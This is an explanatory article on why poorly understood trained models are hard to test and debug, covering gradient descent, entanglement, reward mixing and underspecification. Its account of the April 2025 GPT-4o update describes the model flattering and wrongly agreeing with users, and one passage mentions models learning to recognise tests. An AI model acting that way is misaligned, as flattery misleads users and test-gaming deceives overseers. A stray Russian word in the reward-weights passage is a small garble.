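# Weak understanding of trained models as a cause of development and testing problems in machine learning

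## Trained models compared with written programs

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a function from examples, instead of a programmer writing down the rules. It is now the usual way to build systems that recognise images, transcribe speech or write text. Engineers have long found these systems hard to test and predict, and their faults hard to trace and fix. One explanation, called "the diagnosis" here, is that many of these problems arise because nobody understands trained models, or the training that produces them, well enough.

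### How training makes a model

A trained model is a function with parameters that a learning algorithm set using data. For example, a network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats takes a grid of pixel values as input and outputs a score for each animal. It computes the scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons before it by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A designer chooses the number of layers and how they connect, but nobody chooses the parameters. Modern networks have millions, if not trillions, of them (Nguyen, 2026, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*).

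Training starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers in the training data. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in one line:

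θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose the whole model is "output = w × input", w starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the step changes w from 1 to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. After more steps, w settles near 3. Anyone can say what w means in this one-parameter model, but the parameters of the dog-and-cat network don't come with such an interpretation, although the same rule produced them.

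Training also depends on chance. A random-number generator picks the starting parameters and usually shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines its output. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds generally end with different parameters.

After training, engineers test the model on examples that they kept out of training but drew from the same source. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a routine in which engineers accept the model if it does well on this test, and otherwise change settings such as the learning rate and train again. The routine doesn't require anyone to know how the learned function works.

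Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through more than one round of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. They then shape its behaviour in post-training, by training it to imitate example answers and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives each output a score, called the reward signal, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly released language model whose base training and post-training are both divided into further stages, each with its own data and method. An engineer who asks why such a model gave a certain answer therefore has to consider several stages of training, each building on the last.

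The author of a written program gives each part a purpose. A tax calculator might have one routine that looks up a rate and another that rounds the result, and a tester can run either by itself. If the total is wrong, she can follow the calculation line by line until it departs from what the author intended. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, contrasts this with a network that mistakes a cat for a dog. The error can't be traced to a particular place in the code, and nobody knows what the individual parameters mean.

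One misclassified picture does not prove a network defective if the customer asked for 90 per cent accuracy. Wiesbrock imagines a network that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94 per cent accuracy on average, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Both calculations are correct. With Germany's actual ratio of dogs to cats, the average would be 90.7 per cent.

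The difference is one of degree, because written programs also contain parts that nobody keeps in mind. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) recalls the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Networks have also lately become a little more like programs, in that AI agents can now repair some of them directly. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) calls a network a program "written in weights" and tests whether AI coding agents can debug one. An agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks by moving, reordering or changing the sign of at most 3 per cent of the weights. The agents under test then had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore its performance without further training. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,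 recovered 80 per cent of the lost performance on average, while most of the 19 models recovered between 10 and 38 per cent. No model released before September 2026 repaired more than one of the 42 networks.

That progress is fast, but it was made on a kind of fault that is easier to repair, because each network had worked before and the experimenters made sure the fault could be undone exactly. A network that already mistakes some cats for dogs when its training ends has no earlier, correct version to restore.

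### The diagnosis and its history

The complaint about understanding became a public dispute at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for a paper written with Ben Recht, said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarizes Rahimi's point as that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun pointed out that the telescope came before optical theory and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun added that insistence on provable methods had once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked.

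LeCun did not deny that trained models were poorly understood. The two sides disagreed about whether this was a disgrace or a normal stage of invention. The diagnosis that weak understanding causes development and testing problems is compatible with either view, since an engine can be well worth building before anyone has a theory of how it works and still be hard to repair without one.

Arpteg and colleagues treated weak understanding of trained models as an engineering problem. They identified 12 challenges in development, production and organisation from seven projects with companies ranging from start-ups to multinationals. The projects included a property-valuation network that Swedish banks had used for more than ten years, a weather forecaster and a detector of automated poker players. Testing was a challenge in all seven projects, limited transparency in five and troubleshooting in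 four. They blame "our poor understanding of the inner workings of complex neural networks" for the difficulty of debugging them in the traditional way. They also argue that planning is harder when a team cannot tell how its model works, because the team will struggle to say what to change to get better results.

The cases behind these judgements are more mixed. In one project, the lack of understanding was itself the problem. A network estimated how much oil or gas a well would yield at a given spot, and the exploration engineers wanted to know why its estimate was higher for one place than another. The team could offer only a rough estimate of how much each geological input mattered, which took no account of places where the data were poor. With a bore hole costing more than $1 million, the engineers were highly reluctant to drill based on the network's output.

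In the weather project, part of the system compressed weather data and reconstructed it, but the reconstructions came out badly blurred. The team ran several hundred experiments over two weeks before they found the cause, a subsampling step that discarded detail before compression. In the valuation project, someone accidentally switched on a data-shuffling setting while tidying the code, and the mistake took several days to find and correct. Both faults were ordinary. Weak understanding of neural networks may have lengthened the search, but it is a poor explanation for the wrong setting. Arpteg and colleagues also blame a shortage of debugging tools, and software libraries that do not execute code in the order it was written. Their evidence is the experience of people who worked on the projects, with no comparison between teams that understood more and teams that understood less, so it cannot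 show how much each cause contributed to the delays.

The claim that weak understanding of trained models causes development and testing problems can mean that it allows faults to occur, or only that it makes them slow to find. The second claim is easier to support, and it matters a good deal when each experiment is expensive.

Recent statements are broader and concern much larger systems. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding of AI models lags far behind the ability to deploy them. Researchers rank models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark score shows only whether a model performs well, not why. One of their examples is a group of models that scored very well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often by picking up marks of the particular hospital, such as medical devices in the picture. They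 argue that even extensive testing cannot replace understanding, because testers can cover only the conditions they anticipate, and a pass does not distinguish a model that behaves well from one that has learned to recognise a test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, also describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. It reports an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The report lists both as technical challenges but does not attribute the gap to the poor understanding, a causal link that the diagnosis adds.

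Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning to emerge, but they call present understanding "primitive" and write that, a little over eight years after Rahimi's speech, training and using large models remains "more alchemy than science". People still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI laboratory has a team whose job is to work out what its own models are doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, told them that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would in traditional software: "you're sort of growing it."

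### The finished function and the learning process

"Understanding a model" can mean understanding the finished function or the learning process that produced it, and Stein and Raidl separate the two. An engineer who has the trained dog-and-cat network may not know which features of a picture push the score towards "cat". Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity. The engineer also may not know why training on those photographs, from that seed, led to a function that relies on those features, or whether a hundred more photographs would have changed it. They call this learning opacity.

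An engineer can know a good deal about the function a network has learned and little about the learning process, or the reverse. She might establish that the network relies on grass in the background but be unable to say how another week of training would change that reliance. Or she might forecast the final loss of a training run quite well without knowing how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. Stein and Raidl still expect a better understanding of learning to help explain the function, because learning produces it.

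Lack of access does not explain the difficulty in either case. Simon and colleagues stress that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Engineers choose the update rule and can record every weight, gradient and loss value. Some developers publish much of this record. The *Olmo 3* release includes the text used for base training and all the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. *SwaFlow* (2026) documents a suite of language models with 386 published training states and code that regenerates the data behind any step. The *Apertus 1.5* (2026) release includes a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Outsiders often have much less information about commercial models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. But developers report the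 same difficulty even though they have the full record.

Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, by which they mean concealment. Stein and Raidl use "opacity" for a lack of understanding that persists under full access, so the two papers agree. Each update is simple arithmetic, but the change in one parameter depends on the current values of the others, each step starts where the last one ended, and the photographs or documents used for training have no compact description. In the example with the single weight w, anyone can see that training will end near 3. For a real network, an engineer can look up the value of any parameter after any step she saved, but not whether the network will recognise a cat in snow.

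Researchers disagree about how well this complexity can be understood. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training: its sensitivity to the starting weights, its sensitivity to the data, and the feedback by which each update shapes the next. Removing these would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. Arpteg and colleagues were even more pessimistic about the function that training produces, reasoning that if a problem is irreducibly complex, an accurate explanation of the model will be as complex as the model. Simon and colleagues reply in effect that such an explanation would be as undesirable as a map the size of the world, and that a useful theory would describe coarse regularities and omit the rest.

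Nguyen thinks complexity is only part of the problem. Brains and large collections of molecules are also complex, but biologists and chemists can often tell which level a question belongs to, such as the cell, and can name components with known properties. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, the interaction of layers, the course of training or the data. For engineers, this is perhaps a more serious problem than complexity, because they need some idea of where a fault could be before they can locate it.

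### Four engineering needs and a check

An engineer can do without a complete theory of a model. Most of what she wants from understanding comes down to four abilities, which good practice in ordinary software already provides to a fair degree:

- to work on one part of the system without disturbing the others;
- to infer, from the inputs she has tested, how the system will behave on inputs she has not;
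- to forecast what a change will do before she pays for it, whether the change is to the data, the settings or the length of training;
- to find where a fault arises and fix it without causing new ones.

Difficulty with all four is common in machine learning, but it does not prove that weak understanding is the cause. Missing specifications (statements of what a system should do, precise enough to check), bad data and ordinary bugs could produce the same complaints. A fairer check would compare two teams that start from the same specification, data and code, where one team knows more about how the model works or how training shaped it. If weak understanding is the cause, the better-informed team should devise tests that catch more faults, make better forecasts, or repair the model faster and with less damage. If the extra knowledge makes no difference, weak understanding is not the cause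 of that problem.

The weather project would have to be compared with a team that could see at which layer the detail disappeared. If that team had found the subsampling step in an afternoon, the comparison would support the claim that weak understanding makes faults slow to find, but it would still explain little about why the fault was there.

An engineer can repair a trained model without understanding it, so a successful repair is not enough to show understanding. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a result by Takehi and colleagues, in which an AI model edited 0.016 per cent of the weights in a small language model and raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. An edit this small and effective could reflect knowledge of what those weights did, but it could also come from trying many edits and keeping the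 one that scored best. The paper warns readers to consider this kind of search before crediting the AI model with understanding.

The experiment by Faro and colleagues gives some idea of how to tell the two apart. They built each problem so that fixing any one bug recovered less than 20 per cent of the lost performance. Agents usually found the bugs, but many reversed a correct edit because the score had not yet changed. An agent that relies only on the score will keep discarding correct repairs, whereas one that knows why an edit is right has a reason to keep it and look for the next bug. In the strongest runs, agents kept such edits, but they also compared the network's behaviour on the same inputs before and after each edit and used all the available time, so understanding may not explain their entire lead.

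## How parts of a model and its training depend on one another

In the debugging experiment by Faro and colleagues, a correct repair could leave the score unchanged until the agent had also fixed the other bugs. This is called entanglement, meaning that changing one part of a model or its training alters the effect of the other parts.

### Changing anything changes everything

The best-known account is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is the extra work that results later from building software quickly, and the paper argues that machine learning adds its own kinds to the usual ones. In a model with many inputs, called features, if the values of one feature start to follow a different pattern, training may settle on different weights for all the others. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect.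 The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to learning settings, the selection of data and almost every other adjustment.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so that when one is high the other usually is too. Linear regression on both features gives each a weight of 1. Now an engineer removes x₂ and fits the model again. The best weight on x₁ is its covariance with y, divided by its variance:

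Cov(x₁, x₁ + x₂) / Var(x₁) = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8

x₁ itself has not changed, but its weight has nearly doubled because x₁ now also stands in for the missing feature. The substitute works quite well, with an average squared error of 0.36, whereas the error would have been 1 if the engineer had left the weight alone. But the model now relies on the correlation between the features, which did not matter before. If the correlation later drops to 0, the error rises to 1.64, and the old weight of 1 would have been better. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model is brittle in this way when it gives weight to a feature that is only correlated with the real cause.

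This model is completely transparent and still entangled, so entanglement alone is not evidence of weak understanding. The engineer could have calculated the new weight in advance, because it is always 1 plus the correlation. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, so engineers usually have to make the change, retrain and measure the result. Weak understanding prevents them from working out the effects of a change before making it, though it does not cause the dependence itself.

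### Chains of models

Entanglement also occurs between separate models. Suppose a firm has a model that predicts delivery times in one city and wants predictions for a second. It can get them quickly by training a small model to correct the first model's predictions. If the first model overestimates by ten minutes, the second will learn to subtract ten minutes. When someone later fixes that error in the first model, predictions for the second city will be ten minutes too short. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. It can end in deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

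Retraining the correction would solve the problem in this example, but the engineer may not know that the second model exists, because other teams can read a model's predictions from a log or shared file without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems undeclared consumers and suggest restricting access to guard against them. Programs written by hand also have undeclared consumers, so poor understanding of trained models contributes little to this problem.

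However, retraining does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one network estimates distances from a pair of cameras and others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The first network works with disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two pictures. The researchers replaced this network with one that reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors. One car detector's average precision, a standard score for detection, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

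The likely reason is that the same error in disparity changes the estimated distance more for far objects than for near ones, because distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 500, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 50, and an error of 1 can change the estimate to 10.2 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is 10, and the same error can change the estimate to 55.6 metres. The new network was better on near objects and worse on far ones, and most of the cars were far away.

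The results for pedestrians were more puzzling. The same type of detector dropped from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy training examples of distant pedestrians were interfering with what the detector learned about near ones. When they removed the distant examples, its score recovered to 34.20, and a second type of detector improved from 43.10 to 46.14. This is close to the comparison needed to test the diagnosis, because an idea about what had gone wrong in training led to a repair that retraining alone had not achieved.

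Wu and colleagues trace entanglement between models to a missing specification. Nobody had written down which errors the distance network must avoid, and a low average disparity error was the wrong requirement for finding cars. Their results also show that "everything" in the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything") is an exaggeration, because the second pedestrian detector scored almost the same on one of the two measures before and after the change of network.

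The principle rests largely on engineers' experience. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies that identified 31 types of technical debt, classes the paper by Sculley and colleagues as a conceptual essay. Other companies report similar problems. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a recommendation system in which engineers had set some weights by hand through slow experiments on users, and those weights went out of date as other parts changed. The team's general solution was to train or tune as much of the system as possible together.

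### Why a neural network has no units to test

Training all the parts together keeps them compatible, but it removes the boundaries between them that testers rely on. A unit test checks one part of a program alone, for instance whether the tax calculator's rounding routine turns 10.456 into 10.46. Testers could check the distance network this way too, because distances have right answers.

In end-to-end training, gradient descent adjusts all the layers of a network to reduce the loss at the final output. Nobody specifies what a middle layer should produce, so a tester has nothing to compare its output with. For example, a network of two layers with one weight each might compute b × a × x, where the correct output is 6x. Training from one seed might end with a = 2 and b = 3, and from another with a = 1 and b = 6. Both models are correct, so a test that required a = 2 would reject a correct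 model. Combining a = 2 from the first model with b = 6 from the second gives 12x, which is wrong, because each weight was trained to work with the other weight in its own model.

A real network has millions of such relations. Even if individual neurons have single functions, as some researchers argue, nobody specified those functions beforehand. Engineers can still test the whole network, but a failure gives them little idea which part to change. Systems made of several learned components fall somewhere in between. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an image-captioning system whose components may not have clearly separate responsibilities, so it can be hard to say which one should have prevented a bad caption.

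### Mixed reward signals

In post-training, the goals also affect one another. Developers often score a language model's answers for several qualities and add up the scores. *SMOPD* (2026) points out that scores on different scales can mask one another. For example, if correctness earns 0 or 1 and style earns 0 to 10, a wrong answer with a style score of 6 totals 6 and a correct answer with a style score of 4 totals 5, so training will favour the wrong answer.

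Putting the scores on the same scale does not entirely solve this. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that adding two correlated reward signals counts the part they share twice. Suppose a developer gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two signals with a correlation of 0.8. When the signals are separated into two uncorrelated ones, the effective weights are about 0.85 and 0.49, so the второй signal counts for more than half as much as the first, rather than the ninth she intended. The paper's method for undoing this did not improve held-out accuracy, and when two rewards were nearly identical, it pushed the lighter one down. The formula had predicted that side effect, so this kind of entanglement can be at least partly calculated.

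Effects between subjects are harder to calculate. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) examines estimates of how training on one subject changes the effect of training on another. Covering more of the model's parameters improved the estimates only modestly and used far more memory. Interference between subjects may also be mild. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained the same way on several subjects. The model trained on several subjects did better on 16 of 30 competition problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3.

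*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual post-training, reports a larger trade-off. One model scored 26.9 points higher than its sibling on a customer-service benchmark but 10.6 points lower on a software-repair benchmark. It also nearly stopped making several tool calls in one message, apparently because its training environment had alternated single calls with replies. When given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases. A developer reading the list of rewards would have had little reason to expect this change, even though the explanation is easy to accept in hindsight.

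### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product occurred in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly sycophantic. It agreed with users or praised them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it often tested many small changes to training separately, combined them in a single model and then evaluated the result. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This probably made the shift towards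 sycophancy larger, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test prompts. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good test results against the testers' impressions, and it chose to rely on the results.

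The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

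*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, later gave a somewhat different account of the testing. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day, which counted in its favour.

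### An unforeseeable interaction or a missing test

One way to read the episode is that harmless changes interacted in a way nobody could have foreseen. This would explain why each change passed its own test and the combination still went wrong. But a simple sum could have produced the same pattern. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when training pushes only weakly towards high reward,

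change in sycophancy ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward)

where β is the strength of the push and the covariance measures how far answers that agree with a user's false belief tend to earn higher rewards. When a developer adds reward signals together, their covariances add up too. Suppose the primary signal has a covariance of −0.20 with agreement, and two new signals have +0.15 each. Adding either one leaves a total of −0.05, so sycophancy still falls. Adding both makes the total +0.10, and sycophancy rises. Separate tests would truthfully have found each change safe, but a developer who had measured the three covariances could have predicted the failure.

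Shapira and colleagues also tested whether such measurements predict behaviour. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Average scores can fail to predict the effect of strong optimisation, because a few replies with very high rewards may reverse the direction of the change in sycophancy. OpenAI did not have this paper in 2025, but it could have compared its own reward scores for agreeing and correcting replies.

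The sum covers only reward signals, but the April update also changed how ChatGPT used memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers at Meta have since found a broad effect in a controlled test, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). When they placed a short profile of an invented user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had updated.

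They also found that human preference data favour agreeable answers less than people often assume. Three datasets favoured them by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made false moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of a thumbs-up signal could therefore vary considerably with who clicks and what they are talking about. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for models trained without one or other change, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

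The other reading, that OpenAI lacked an obvious test and made a poor decision, explains the launch better. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after OpenAI's account, considers the biggest mistake to be that OpenAI trusted the evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its tests.

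A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault even if nobody understood its cause, so weak understanding is a poor excuse for the launch. It better explains why OpenAI produced the fault and could not remove it cleanly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. With a good test, OpenAI could have rejected both versions, but it would still have had to find out how to remove the flattery and keep the improvements.

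## Why models with equal test scores can behave differently

OpenAI's March and April versions of GPT-4o were trained differently, so it is not very surprising that they behaved differently. But two models can also behave differently after training on the same data with the same code, even when they score equally well on the same held-out test. Sometimes only the random seed differs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

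The paper's definition of underspecification starts with all the functions that a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Each function has an expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, which a held-out test estimates. Many functions may come close to the lowest loss that training can reach. The paper calls this set of near-optimal functions F*, and a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. These functions all get about the same held-out score, so the score can't help an engineer choose between them. This is harmless unless they behave differently on other inputs that matter.

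Suppose every dog in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every cat sits on a carpet. A network can get a perfect score by relying on either the animal or the surface under it. Held-out photographs from the same collection follow the same pattern, so both kinds of network pass. A tester would need a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a cat on grass, to tell them apart.

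Underspecification differs from failures in which the wrong feature helps predict the labels in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information not in the picture, so a network that ignored the ink would have done worse on the held-out test. An engineer who retrains that network with a new seed should expect the same fault. If the fault comes from underspecification instead, retraining may remove it without lowering the held-out score.

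### An epidemic with two forecasts

The clearest example in the paper has only two parameters. A standard model of epidemics divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person remains infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

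dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that rate. Suppose it is 0.1 per day, which doubles the number of infections about every week. A transmission rate β of 0.3 with an infectious period D of 5 days fits, because 0.3 − 1/5 = 0.1. So does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 days, because 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1. If a forecaster holds out a few of the early days as a test, both versions pass.

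Their forecasts for the peak are far apart. The average number of people whom one case infects at the outset is R₀ = βD, which is 1.5 for the first pair of values and 3 for the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

which gives about 6 per cent when R₀ is 1.5 and 30 per cent when it is 3. In a city of a million people, that is a difference between roughly 63,000 and 300,000 people ill at once. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

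### Stress tests of identical training runs

The researchers looked for such differences in real systems by training the same model many times with small arbitrary changes, usually to the seed. They checked that the copies did about equally well on a held-out test, then gave them three types of stress test. A stratified test scores a model separately on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses inputs from a changed source, such as blurred photographs or a new type of camera. A contrastive test alters an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, a system that rates the similarity of sentences should not rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

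In the largest image experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers also took BiT, a bigger network already trained on a larger image collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs corrupted at the strongest level, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

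| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low or altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The seed hardly affected accuracy on ordinary photographs, but for ResNet-50 the standard deviation of accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 with similar average accuracy gave different answers for 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

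However, most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and no seed avoided more than a fraction of that loss, so differences between seeds can't explain most of it. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of F*, so other training choices might produce a much more robust network with the same held-out score. That may be true, but the experiment with 50 seeds doesn't show it.

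The medical evidence is stronger for eye disease than for skin conditions. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. A statistical check suggested that the smaller number of pictures from the new camera (287, against 3,712 in the standard test) was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). The accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers also varied more within some skin types. Chance could easily explain this in one of the two types that stood out (p = 0.29), and less easily in the other (p = 0.03).

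In a more telling case, fifteen networks, made from five seeds for each of three designs, used hospital records to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard measure of precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the times of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and spread out. Two networks that differed only in seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test, so relying on hospital routine gave no advantage there, unlike relying on ink in the skin-lesion pictures.

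In the language experiments, the team trained five copies of BERT, a 340-million-parameter model, from different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on HANS, a stress test built to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. The rank correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best standard score would barely have helped on HANS. In a separate task, the team extended the contrastive test about doctors to many professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

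Later work found the same problem in reward models, the networks that supply the reward signal in much post-training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that scored similarly on data like their training data. When two models pretrained with different random seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. A developer who used one instead of the other would encourage somewhat different behaviour without intending to.

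### Seed differences in newer language models

These models were small by current standards, and some later results suggest that scale helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next piece of text. The models grew more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models returned to agreement faster, and the smallest never did. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs, for models of up to 410 million parameters, and found some outliers. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, a negligible difference for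 most purposes.

Underspecification should show least in average scores on familiar tasks. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 pretraining runs that differed only in seed and finished with losses within 5 per cent of one another. After fine-tuning on the same task, 15 runs generalised fairly well to unfamiliar examples, 47 were borderline and 216 did not generalise. Accuracy on familiar examples could not be used to identify the runs that failed, because they had learned those examples just as well. Changing the fine-tuning seed affected generalisation much less than changing the pretraining seed, except in the borderline runs.

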